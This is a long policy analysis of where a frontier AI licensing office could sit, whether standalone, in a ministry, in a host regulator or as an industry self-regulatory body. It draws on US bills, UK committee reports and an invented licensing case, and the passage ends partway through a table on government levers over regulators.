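# Should a frontier AI licensing body stand alone or be part of a general digital regulator?

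## What a frontier AI licence decides, and where the licensing office could sit

Frontier AI licensing is a proposed form of regulation that would require a company to get permission from a public authority before it trains, uses or releases one of the most capable AI models. The authority could refuse permission, attach conditions to it, or later withdraw it. US federal law contains no such requirement. In November 2026, Tam found in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that the federal measures were largely voluntary and that the bills with mandatory duties had not yet passed.

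A legislature that wanted a licence would also have to decide who issues it. It could create a new body with no other job, or give the task to a general digital regulator that already has several duties across digital markets, such as online content, telecoms, data or competition. Views on licensing do not settle this choice, and at least one prominent critic of licensing still wants a dedicated AI regulator.

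### Frontier models, thresholds and licences

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, so the set of frontier models keeps changing. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and its size is the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists, and legislators have instead tied duties to a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the duties apply. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) puts the threshold at 10^25 operations in EU law and 10^26 in California and New York.

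*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 researchers from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, makes the case for such a threshold and gives 10^26 operations as an example. It is simple, a firm can tell before it starts training whether the law covers it, and a firm that can pay for that much computation can probably pay to comply. The main defect, which the paper acknowledges, is that better algorithms extract more capability from the same number of operations each year, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. One remedy the paper suggests is to lower the threshold over time according to a formula.

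The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, objected that risk depends heavily on where people use a system, and that the threshold of 10^26 operations was higher than the computation used to train any model then in operation. The second objection is now out of date, since New York's law uses the same threshold and OpenAI and Anthropic have to register under it.

A licence is permission that a firm must obtain before starting an activity and that the issuer can withdraw. It differs from milder tools mainly in that the firm may not proceed if the licensing office does nothing. Under registration, a firm identifies itself to the government and carries on. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes such a scheme, in which developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must register by 1 January 2027, publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.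 An audit checks a firm's conduct against rules that already bind it, and Illinois will require one every year from 2028, according to Tam. In voluntary testing, a firm lets outsiders examine a model and may ignore what they find. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, reported that in July 2026 the White House was close to finishing a framework for such tests before release, though there was some doubt about how voluntary it would be. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) characterises the California, New York and Illinois laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, none of which requires a firm to wait for approval.

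### Where the proposal came from

Licensing reached a wide audience on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman first proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licences. He also proposed tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as one for whether it can replicate itself, and audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, asked for a safety review like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. Christina Montgomery of IBM pointed to existing regulators. Senator Christopher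 Coons answered that those bodies are under-resourced and lack many of the powers they need.

Senator Mazie Hirono then asked whether the witnesses had in mind something like the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer protection, or the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Neither Altman nor Marcus took up the comparison. Altman replied that he wanted the licence for later and more powerful systems. Marcus leaned towards the FDA and thought that elements of several agencies would probably be necessary, but said he was no expert on the point.

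Anderljung and colleagues developed the idea in the same year. They treated licensing as the strictest of several tools, suited only to the highest-risk activities, and thought it might be excessive for the models of 2023. In a footnote, they declined to say which new or existing agency would be best, and their closing list of open problems includes where the authority should sit and what checks would stop a government from abusing it. Several of them worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, companies that a licence would bind, so their support can be read as an admission against their employers' interests or as a bid for a protected market.

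Critics took the second reading. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, argued in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) that licences shut out competitors and enrich their holders, as he thought radio spectrum licences had done. He added that anyone can download and modify open models, so unlicensed AI would spread as pirate radio does. R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* argues that incumbents would help to write the first rules and use them to raise rivals' costs, and that no single agency can be expert in every use of AI. Anderljung and colleagues accept much of the concern about competition. They propose to license only a small number of very expensive projects, subsidise compliance for smaller entrants, and pair the regime with powers against abuse of market dominance. That narrow scope also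 weakens R Street's point about expertise, since an office that licenses frontier training need not judge the use of AI in policing or in music. The reply on open models is weaker because it holds only while the most dangerous capabilities require resources that few actors have, which Anderljung and colleagues list as an assumption. Wheeler still wanted a new federal agency to set and enforce standards. Where to put a licensing office matters only if a legislature decides to create some licensing power, and what follows assumes that it has.

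### Before training, before internal use, before release

The law could require permission at any or all of these points. It could license each training run or release separately, or license the firm, as banking law does.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a gradual move towards requiring permission before training. Companies would first notify the government of planned runs. Later they would submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the run is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear power plants already produce such documents. Eventually the regulator would have to approve each run before it starts, as regulators now do for certain high-risk biological experiments and rocket launches. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) goes further and would require developers to make the safety case for a model's release before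 development begins. It bases this on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies an aircraft's design and separately certifies the manufacture of copies.

Refusal at this stage is attractive because the firm has not yet spent the money and there is no model to steal. But the decision would rest entirely on forecasts, and Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that there was no rigorous way to predict whether a planned model would have dangerous capabilities. The aviation parallel looks strained here, because an aircraft designer can calculate a lot about a wing before it is built. A closer match may be another example Anderljung and colleagues give, the special certificate that US law requires before anyone test-flies an experimental aircraft. It comes with operating restrictions and does not presume that the design is safe.

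Permission before internal use covers the period when a company is using a finished model internally but has not released it to the public. Anderljung and colleagues noted that staff and contractors often use models in this period, that thieves can take them, and that a company may never intend to release some of them. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is generally wary of new rules, but he thinks requiring labs to evaluate internal models before using them to build successors is one of the more practical ideas. He also asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model is safe enough. At this point the office can test a real model while few people are exposed to it, but it is hard for the office to know when the period has begun because no public event marks the start.

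The familiar form of licence is permission before release, which Marcus described to the Senate. Similarly, a drug company may not sell a medicine until a regulator has reviewed its trials. The evidence is best at this stage, but the applicant also has the strongest incentive to press for a quick answer. A release licence alone does not address theft of the model or risky use within the firm.

### From a ministry to an industry body

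Britain's Ofcom shows how broad a general digital regulator's job can be. It licenses broadcasters and the use of radio spectrum, oversees telecoms networks and the postal service, and enforces the Online Safety Act's duties on social media and search companies. The FCC's job is similarly broad. By Wheeler's account, it issues and enforces more than three million spectrum licences, for uses that range from mobile phones and satellites to amateur radio. It also sets technical standards for every device that emits a radio signal, including toys, and sends out direction-finding vehicles to locate pirate stations. Such regulators therefore have experience with licensing, but a spectrum licence mainly determines who may use a frequency without interference. An office that handles millions of these licences has to work largely by routine, whereas a frontier AI office would have only a handful of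 cases, each different from the last.

Giving licensing to Ofcom or the FCC is one of several options. The simplest is an office in a ministry, with a politician formally in charge. A current US bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to issue training permits, according to The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*.

A second arrangement is a unit inside a host regulator, whose leaders would control the unit's budget and could overrule it. R Street describes a 2022 proposal of this type, for a Bureau of Technology inside the FTC that would have received companies' assessments of their algorithms. A unit is ring-fenced if a statute protects its budget, staff and decisions from the rest of the host.

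A standalone body has its own statute, leadership and budget, and no other regulatory duties. Altman's "new agency" most naturally means a body of this kind. For the United Kingdom, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) tentatively favours an independent regulator for frontier AI companies that would draw on the government's separate AI Security Institute for expertise. The institute would then be an evaluator, which tests models and reports its findings but does not decide what a company may do. One reason for the split is a fear that enforcement powers would damage the institute's cooperation with the companies. In November 2026, Australia announced a similar division, with a "new targeted regulator" to enforce duties and its AI Safety Institute to supply technical knowledge. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists those duties, which do not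 include a licence requirement.

A supervised self-regulatory organisation is the option furthest from the state. The industry funds it, and it writes and enforces rules under the supervision of a public regulator. In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority regulates stockbrokers this way, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission.

### Separation and independence

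The options in that range differ in both organisational separation and legal independence. Organisational separation means that the licensing body is a different institution from other regulators. Legal independence means that the law protects its decisions from direction by ministers or a president. A legislature can grant either one without the other, so the range is not a single scale of independence with the ministry at the bottom and the standalone body near the top.

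Ireland's Data Protection Commission is both separate and independent. It is an institution of its own, and EU law requires it to act free of outside instruction. The US Environmental Protection Agency is separate but not independent, since it belongs to no cabinet department but the president can dismiss its administrator at will. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks and insurers, is independent but not separate. It is part of the Bank of England, and a committee of the Bank, not a minister, takes its main decisions. The FDA's drug reviewers are neither separate nor independent. They work in an agency that also regulates food, cosmetics and tobacco, and the agency sits in a department whose secretary answers to the president.

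The FDA example deserves some weight because advocates of AI licensing cite that agency most readily. The AI Now Institute attributes the FDA's strength to its control over market access, since a company cannot legally market a drug without the agency's approval. If that is right, a good part of a licensing body's strength comes from its power to grant or refuse approval, wherever it sits in government.

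### One application, from filing to withdrawal

In an invented example, a firm called Larkspur wants to train a model with 10^27 operations, ten times the Californian threshold and a hundred times the European one. It plans to use 250,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Together they perform 10^20 a second, so the run will take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Larkspur would pass the European threshold on the second day and the Californian one on the twelfth. Nothing visible happens at either moment, so the office has to act on the plan. Suppose the law requires permission at all three points.

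Larkspur files its application four months before the planned start. It reports the number of operations, the capabilities it expects based on smaller models, its defences against theft, and its testing plan. The office first checks the operation count, because a firm that counts only part of its training could report a figure below the threshold and escape the regime.

The engineers then examine the forecasts and find most of them plausible, but the range for offensive hacking ability is too wide to be very useful. Inspectors visit the data centre. The office grants the training licence on condition that Larkspur stops after 3 × 10^26 operations, around day 35, and tests a saved copy of the half-trained model.

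Who signs the licence depends on where the licensing office sits. In a ministry, it is the minister or an official who reports to the minister. In a host regulator, it may be a board that also handles matters such as broadcasting disputes. In a ring-fenced unit, it would be the unit's own committee, and in a standalone body, it would be the head of that body. In a self-regulatory organisation, staff paid by Larkspur and its competitors would make the first decision, which a public regulator could overturn.

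Larkspur could also go to court. The AI Now Institute points out that since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, American courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. If the law did not say whether "training" includes later fine-tuning, a judge would decide the question independently. The institute advises that the statute expressly give the agency authority to resolve such ambiguities.

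After training ends, Larkspur wants to use the model to write code and run experiments for the model's successor. Tests show that it finds software flaws better than forecast. The office permits internal use only on isolated machines, with a log of everything the model does.

The office decides how a model may be released using a scale that Anderljung and colleagues proposed. A model that poses no severe risk needs no special restriction. At the other extreme, a developer should not deploy a model if its risks are severe and the developer cannot reduce them with enough confidence. Two kinds of model fall between these extremes: those whose tests leave notable uncertainty, which need a period of close monitoring, and those with some severe risks but also safe uses, such as Larkspur's. The office allows Larkspur to offer its model from its own servers, with identity checks on customers, but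 forbids the firm to publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

Seven months later, a customer builds software around the model that lets it carry out intrusions it had failed at in the release tests. Larkspur reports the problem but cannot fix it, so the office suspends the release licence and then withdraws it. Larkspur switches off the service, which ends access to the model because the weights never left the firm. If Larkspur had published the weights, the office could have punished the firm but could not have recalled the copies.

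A training licence is harder to enforce at a distance. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that block very large training runs unless the chips hold a cryptographic licence with an expiry date. An authority could then end permission by not renewing the licence. Without such hardware, the office depends on inspectors and courts. It also faces more resistance than it did at the start, because thousands of businesses now rely on the model and will complain to whoever signed the order.

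The table shows what each step requires. Several of the powers, including debarment (banning a person or firm from the regulated activity), come from the AI Now Institute's list for an FDA-style regulator.

| Step | Information | Skills | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | Planned operations, chips and sites; forecast capabilities; security and test plans | Estimating computation; handling confidential files | Require a filing; demand documents; penalise false figures |
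| Assessment | Results from smaller models; security designs; knowledge of likely attackers | Model evaluation; information security; biology and cyber expertise | Inspect sites; commission outside tests |
| Training decision | Assessors' findings; the firm's response | Judging acceptable risk; administrative law | Make rules; grant, delay or refuse; attach conditions |
| Internal use | Tests during and after training; logs of use | Evaluating models that act autonomously | Halt a run; restrict use inside the firm |
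| Release | Full test results; planned safeguards; intended customers | Testing safeguards against determined misuse | Limit the form of release; forbid publication of weights |
| Withdrawal | Incident reports; repeat assessments; other agencies' findings | Investigation; litigation; work at short notice | Suspend at once; withdraw; fine; debar; share confidential information with other agencies |

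## Arrangements proposed in the United States and the United Kingdom

Few of the proposals that American and British politicians and companies had put forward by December 2026 would require a licence for each training run. The bill for a Department of Artificial Intelligence would, because the department would issue training permits, but none of the twelve proposals in the table below would. Some of the twelve would license the developer, the release of a model, or an independent verification organisation, which is a private auditor that a government approves to check a developer's safety claims. Others would require no licence but would let an official stop a dangerous model in an emergency. An argument for putting one of these lighter schemes in a particular department may therefore not hold for licensing each training run, which requires much more of the office responsible.

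A dash marks a point that reports of the proposal leave open.

| Proposal | Location | Who appoints the head | Funding | What the licence covers | Power over training | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025) | Host: Department of Energy | Programme answers to the Energy Secretary | — | Nothing yet; release requires taking part in government tests | — | Has not passed |
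| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Host: Department of Commerce | Commerce Secretary | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 | No developer or model; provides for outside audits | — | Sponsors split it into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July 2026) | Host: Department of Commerce | Commerce Secretary | No authorised sum | Auditors | Commerce Secretary can suspend development in an emergency | In House committee; one sponsor is rewriting it |
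| Hassabis's Frontier AI Standards Body (July 2026) | Self-regulatory organisation under federal oversight | — | Industry | Nothing; experts review models | — | Proposal only |
| Treasury plan (July 2026) | Self-regulatory organisation under the Securities and Exchange Commission | — | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Under White House review when reported in July |
| National AI Charter Authority (October 2026) | Standalone, with wide duties | — | Charter fees | Developer; also release of high-risk systems | Through the developer's charter only | Framework without bill text |
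| Anthropic's draft bill (October 2026) | — | — | — | Nothing; a judge must approve any block | None over training reported | Draft in circulation |
| Digital Platform Commission Act (2023) | New general digital regulator | President, with Senate consent | — | — | Probably none | Has not passed |
| Graham-Warren bill (2023) | New general digital regulator | President, with Senate consent | — | The largest online platforms | Probably none | Has not passed |
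| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (November 2026) | New regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute | — | — | No general licence; regulator can prohibit deployment | Regulator can pause high-risk training | Recommendation |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights (September 2026) | New AI regulator for all sectors | — | — | High-risk systems, before release or deployment | Ban on developing some very powerful systems | Recommendation |
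| Lord Holmes's AI Authority bill (2023, 2025) | New coordinating authority | — | — | Neither developers nor models | None | Has not passed |

### The Department of Energy or the Department of Commerce

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the Department of Energy run a testing programme for frontier AI. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the department would have 90 days from enactment to start the programme, parts of which could be classified. Every developer whose model took more than 10^26 operations to train would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that released a model without complying, even as open source, would pay at least $1 million a day.

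This resembles a release licence, but a developer breaks the ban by not complying with the programme, not by failing its tests. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent form of oversight to Congress, including any licensing requirements. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Hawley and Blumenthal wanted test results to shape the permanent rules, so the programme could later move from the Energy Department to another body.

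The case for the Department of Energy is that it already runs some of the world's most capable supercomputers and has deep experience of national security research. Biometric Update predicted that civil-liberties advocates and the industry would ask why an energy department should control access to the market when Congress could create an independent commission. The supercomputers are a good reason to have the department test models, but a weaker reason to have it decide which models a company may sell.

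The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's main office for testing AI models, is part of the Department of Commerce and has never had its own statute. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have established the centre in law. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that the draft authorised $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029. The draft also let the centre pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows. It would have given CAISI some features of a ring-fenced unit, but the Commerce Secretary would have appointed its director and Congress would still have had to approve its funding each year.

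The sponsors split up that version over the summer. The draft ran to 269 pages, and Saxena (2026) explained in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that it would have gone to as many as eight House committees if filed whole. Eleven bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, and the safety rules for the largest models became the FRONTIER Act, which went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

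The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives almost all of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security rather than to CAISI. The bill creates this post in one line of its definitions, as an official "who shall be appointed by the Secretary", whereas the president nominates the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. The bill does not include the $100 million a year or the authority to offer higher pay. Yet the new office would have 180 days to write three sets of rules: minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, the terms on which it licenses auditors, and a test for when a change to a model or framework is large enough to trigger new duties.

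The June draft presumably chose Commerce because CAISI was already there. That reason is weaker for a bill that creates a new office within the department. CAISI might still gain a statutory basis through H.R. 9363, because the House Science Committee's text would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation in Commerce under a different under secretary. If both bills passed and that centre took over CAISI's testing, the department's testing and licensing staff would work in separate offices.

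The FRONTIER Act would license auditors. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of the benchmarks and methods it will use. The under secretary would have to revoke the licence if models that the auditor verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the auditor had found the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. The bill defines "adequate" to mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years would have to hire a licensed auditor.

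A separate section of the bill does cover training. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, internal use or deployment after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute, through certain kinds of dangerous behaviour or assistance, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day.

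These orders cover the same three points as Larkspur's licence, but they reverse the burden of proof. Under the FRONTIER Act, Larkspur could start without permission, and the government would have to show an imminent danger to stop it. An office with no money and few staff would find that much harder than refusing a licence. Federal officials could also restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only under this section, so another agency could not step in if Commerce was slow.

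Anderljung and colleagues suggested a compute threshold that falls over time, but lowering it under either the Energy bill or the Commerce bill would need another vote in Congress. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of the models covered, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. The under secretary at Commerce could raise the threshold without Congress but could not lower it.

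### An industry-funded body under the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI under federal oversight. A board of independent technical experts would review models, and the body would work with government agencies and the national laboratories on tests for cyber and biological threats. Industry would fund the body, because the work needs expensive staff and a lot of computation. Hassabis compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (Finra), which oversees stockbrokers. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the idea.

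That same week, Bloomberg reporters Eastland and Cook described a similar plan inside the Trump administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as Finra does. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it, and the president had not yet seen it.

The two plans respond to a complaint that government intervention was unpredictable. In June the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI made significant changes to one of its own at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government had gone further than the safety problems justified. A standing body with published tests would tell them in advance what to expect. Eastland and Cook's sources said the plan was also meant to satisfy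 Wall Street firms worried about AI-enabled hacking, and that both industries would help set the standards.

The case for the SEC as a host is weaker. It is the only American agency in these proposals with experience of supervising an industry-funded regulator. But it regulates securities markets, and in July neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed on a public exchange. Eastland and Cook found that officials had not settled what the SEC would do, who would pay, or what kind of assessment the new body would carry out. Finra's authority derives from the SEC's, and an AI body would presumably need a new statute before it could forbid anyone to train or release a model. Hassabis's plan, as Bloomberg reported it, includes reviews and test protocols but no licence for training.

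### A company charter and a judge's order

Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic representative from Washington State, published a framework on 1 October 2026 that comes closest to a standalone body. The framework, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), is modelled on the charters that national banks must hold. A new National AI Charter Authority, funded by charter fees, would approve AI companies, check their compliance and manage federal testing. Charters would need renewal after ten years. Before releasing a high-risk system, a company would have to demonstrate the system's safety in an isolated government facility and get federal approval. Federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown.

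The framework is less of a standalone regulator than it looks, because the Authority would grant charters only to companies worth less than $1 billion, and Congress would approve the larger ones. Every leading frontier developer is worth far more than that. The Authority's experts would supervise those companies, but legislators would decide whether they could operate at all, and such a vote would attract lobbying. The Authority's mission would also be broad. Charters would bar AI companies from owning both models and infrastructure, put a union representative on their boards, and restrict their use of copyrighted work and personal data. A broad charter makes sense for Jayapal's concern, which is the power of AI companies in general, but it makes the framework a poor test of an office that only judges dangerous models.

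The framework would affect training indirectly, by requiring AI companies to hold a charter to operate. Under the published terms, a chartered company would not need separate permission for each training run. The framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a cloud provider that trains its own models would need a charter.

Anthropic's draft bill relies less on an agency. The company confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating the bill in Congress. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reported that the government could, with a judge's prior approval, block a model's release or use if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Developers would also have to test their most powerful models, publish findings and accept independent evaluation.

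The danger that triggers action under the draft is almost the same as in the FRONTIER Act, but a judge would decide first, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary issue an order and defend it afterwards. It therefore matters less which department brings the case, although that department still needs people who can explain the evidence in court. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The reported power covers release and use, so a developer could apparently finish training a model that a court would later forbid it to release.

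### A commission for the whole digital economy

An older group of proposals would create a general digital regulator that also covers AI. Two days after Altman's testimony in May 2023, Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch introduced the Digital Platform Commission Act, which would create an agency to oversee digital technology, including AI. In July 2023, Senators Lindsey Graham and Elizabeth Warren introduced a bill to create a digital consumer protection commission. The president would nominate the commissioners of both agencies, and the Senate would confirm them. Neither bill passed before that Congress ended in January 2025.

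Graham and Warren proposed a licence for the largest online platforms. The requirement would depend on the size of a company's platform, so a developer that ran no large platform would not need a licence. Bennet and Welch's commission could probably act on a chatbot with many users, but a model in training has no users, so a law about platforms gives a regulator little basis to act until someone offers the model to the public. Neither bill looks able to cover frontier training without an explicit amendment.

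Tom Wheeler made the fullest argument for such an agency that summer in Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*. He thought an agency had to put AI at the centre of its remit, and he warned against "bolting it on to existing authority". This counts against using the FCC, his own former agency, as the host. But he also argued that the companies leading in AI had spent years collecting personal data and dominating online markets, and that nobody could address AI's effects on privacy, competition or misinformation without first addressing those practices. This argument supports giving a digital agency a broad remit.

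The second argument is persuasive for the harms Wheeler had in mind, but less so for frontier training. An investigator who knows how a search company uses personal data has learned little about whether a new model can break into a power grid. In addition, OpenAI and Anthropic did not grow out of the old platform businesses.

Wheeler wanted his agency to regulate through codes of conduct rather than training licences. The agency would identify a problem and set a deadline, a group drawn from industry, civil society and government would draft a code, and the agency would approve or edit it line by line before enforcing it. He said oversight should address the technology's effects on people rather than manage the technology itself. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had already endorsed the idea of a federal digital regulator, so support for a broad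 agency extended beyond critics of large technology companies.

### After the November elections

The November 2026 midterm elections gave the Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the margins at at least 259 to 173 in the House and at 56 to 44 in the Senate. Any bill still pending when the old Congress ends on 3 January lapses, and a sponsor who wants to pursue it must reintroduce it.

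The result has changed the FRONTIER Act more than any other proposal. In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a possible full House vote in December. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico was reporting by the end of November that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, call for more incident reports, and require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI systems to build their successors. None of the reported changes would move the office out of Commerce, restore its funding, or add a licence for training.

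Democrats have a reason to reconsider the Commerce Department as the location. President Trump's Commerce Secretary alone would choose the under secretary, and House Democrats are already investigating that Secretary's decisions on AI chip exports. Democrats could ask for the under secretary to be confirmed by the Senate, or for a commission outside the department, though how far Congress may protect such officials from dismissal is a separate legal question.

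They do not have enough votes to legislate alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House. Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces", according to The Straits Times. Some incoming committee leaders were also lobbying against a select panel on AI because it would take subjects away from their committees, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues. Some of those leaders may object to a new agency for the same reason, since Congress would have to decide which committee oversees it.

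### The two committee reports in Westminster

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for Growth* on 18 November 2026. SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, summarises its main recommendation as a new regulator "distinct from AISI", the AI Security Institute. The regulator could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. Of the proposals in the table, this one gives a regulator the clearest power over training, although developers would not need permission before every run.

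Under the committee's plan, ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, because they answer to Parliament. The institute would supply technical evidence, and a regulator would enforce the resulting standard. The regulator could decide individual cases independently while ministers kept control of the standard. The committee wanted a regulator because the institute has no legislation behind it and depends on companies' cooperation. Developers had told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that each company set its own safety threshold and judged for itself whether it had met it.

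The phrase "new regulator" suggests a new institution, but the reasons SCL reports are for separating the regulator from the institute, not from Ofcom. A new unit inside Ofcom would be just as distinct from the institute as a standalone regulator.

Two months earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, had complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that many regulators deal with some of the harms of AI but no single body coordinates them, leaving some people unprotected. The committee asked for an AI bill and a new regulator. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* describes a single, independent statutory body that would take complaints, watch for new risks, write codes of practice and impose sanctions on AI companies. High-risk systems might need approval before release or deployment, according to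 Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026).

That approval would apply to finished systems. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026) reports that the committee also wanted the law to prohibit the development of very powerful systems, such as artificial general intelligence. Depending on its wording and exceptions, such a ban could restrict frontier developers more than a licence would.

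Before making its recommendation, the committee heard evidence in February from Ofcom and the data protection and equality regulators, as Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reported. None of the three can refuse or approve a new AI product in advance. They favoured a coordinating body over a single large regulator, arguing that sector regulators understand their own fields best. Baroness Chakrabarti, a committee member, replied by comparing AI to medicines, which she said no developed country would leave without a specific regulator. The committee sided with her and asked for a new body. Ofcom's evidence weighs modestly against making it the host, since approving AI in advance would be a new kind of decision for Ofcom and it did not ask for the role.

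Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), three lawyers at the firm Brabners, doubt in *AI & Human Rights* that one body could know enough about every sector. R Street's similar objection was weak against a frontier licensing office, but it is stronger here because the Joint Committee's regulator would oversee uses of AI across the whole economy. That regulator would be new and independent, but its remit would be closer to a general digital regulator's than to a standalone licensing body's.

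### Lord Holmes's bill and the government's position

The Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, which the Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond introduced in 2023 and again in 2025, takes the idea of coordination furthest. It would have ministers create an AI Authority to check that existing regulators take account of AI, look for gaps between their responsibilities, and accredit independent auditors. The Authority would not license developers or models, and it would have no power over training.

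In a Lords debate in June 2026, Holmes argued for a bill and asked the minister what happens in a field that has no competent regulator (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Frontier training is one such field, because it takes place before anyone has put the model to a use that a sector regulator would recognise. Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, opposed a single AI regulator and wanted a short law telling existing regulators to follow common principles. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, had drafted a bill to make the AI Security Institute an independent statutory body. He argued that a future government could repurpose or close the institute overnight because it is a unit of a government department. Under his bill, the institute would test models and advise ministers, who would act on the advice.

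Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the government, said that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, by regulators who already understand their sectors. The government had asked 19 regulators for plans to enable safe innovation with AI. Her answer covers hospitals, banks and schools, but not the period before a model is put to use, which several peers had raised. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, from her own party, reminded her that the government had promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models.

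The government's reply to the Joint Committee was due by 14 November. On 17 November, Ludlam and colleagues still described it as expected, and no reply has been found since. Governments normally answer a select committee within two months, so the reply to *Guardrails for Growth* should follow in January 2027. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, has told MPs that he wants an international agreement on AI safety at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four safeguards he proposed: human control of AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of how companies manage those risks, and public benefit. A government could adopt all four without creating a licence or a new regulator. The only new domestic body he announced is a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

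## Independence from ministers and presidents

A regulator is independent of its government if it can make decisions the government dislikes and have them stand. Suppose Larkspur's application for a training licence is pending, and the president wants the office to approve it before a foreign rival finishes a similar model. Even if the law doesn't let him grant the licence himself, he may have several other ways to get it approved.

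| Lever | How a government could use it on Larkspur's application | Usual protection |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Choose a head who already favours approval | Consent of the legislature; required qualifications |
| Fixed term | Decline to reappoint a head whose term is ending | Long terms that nobody can renew |
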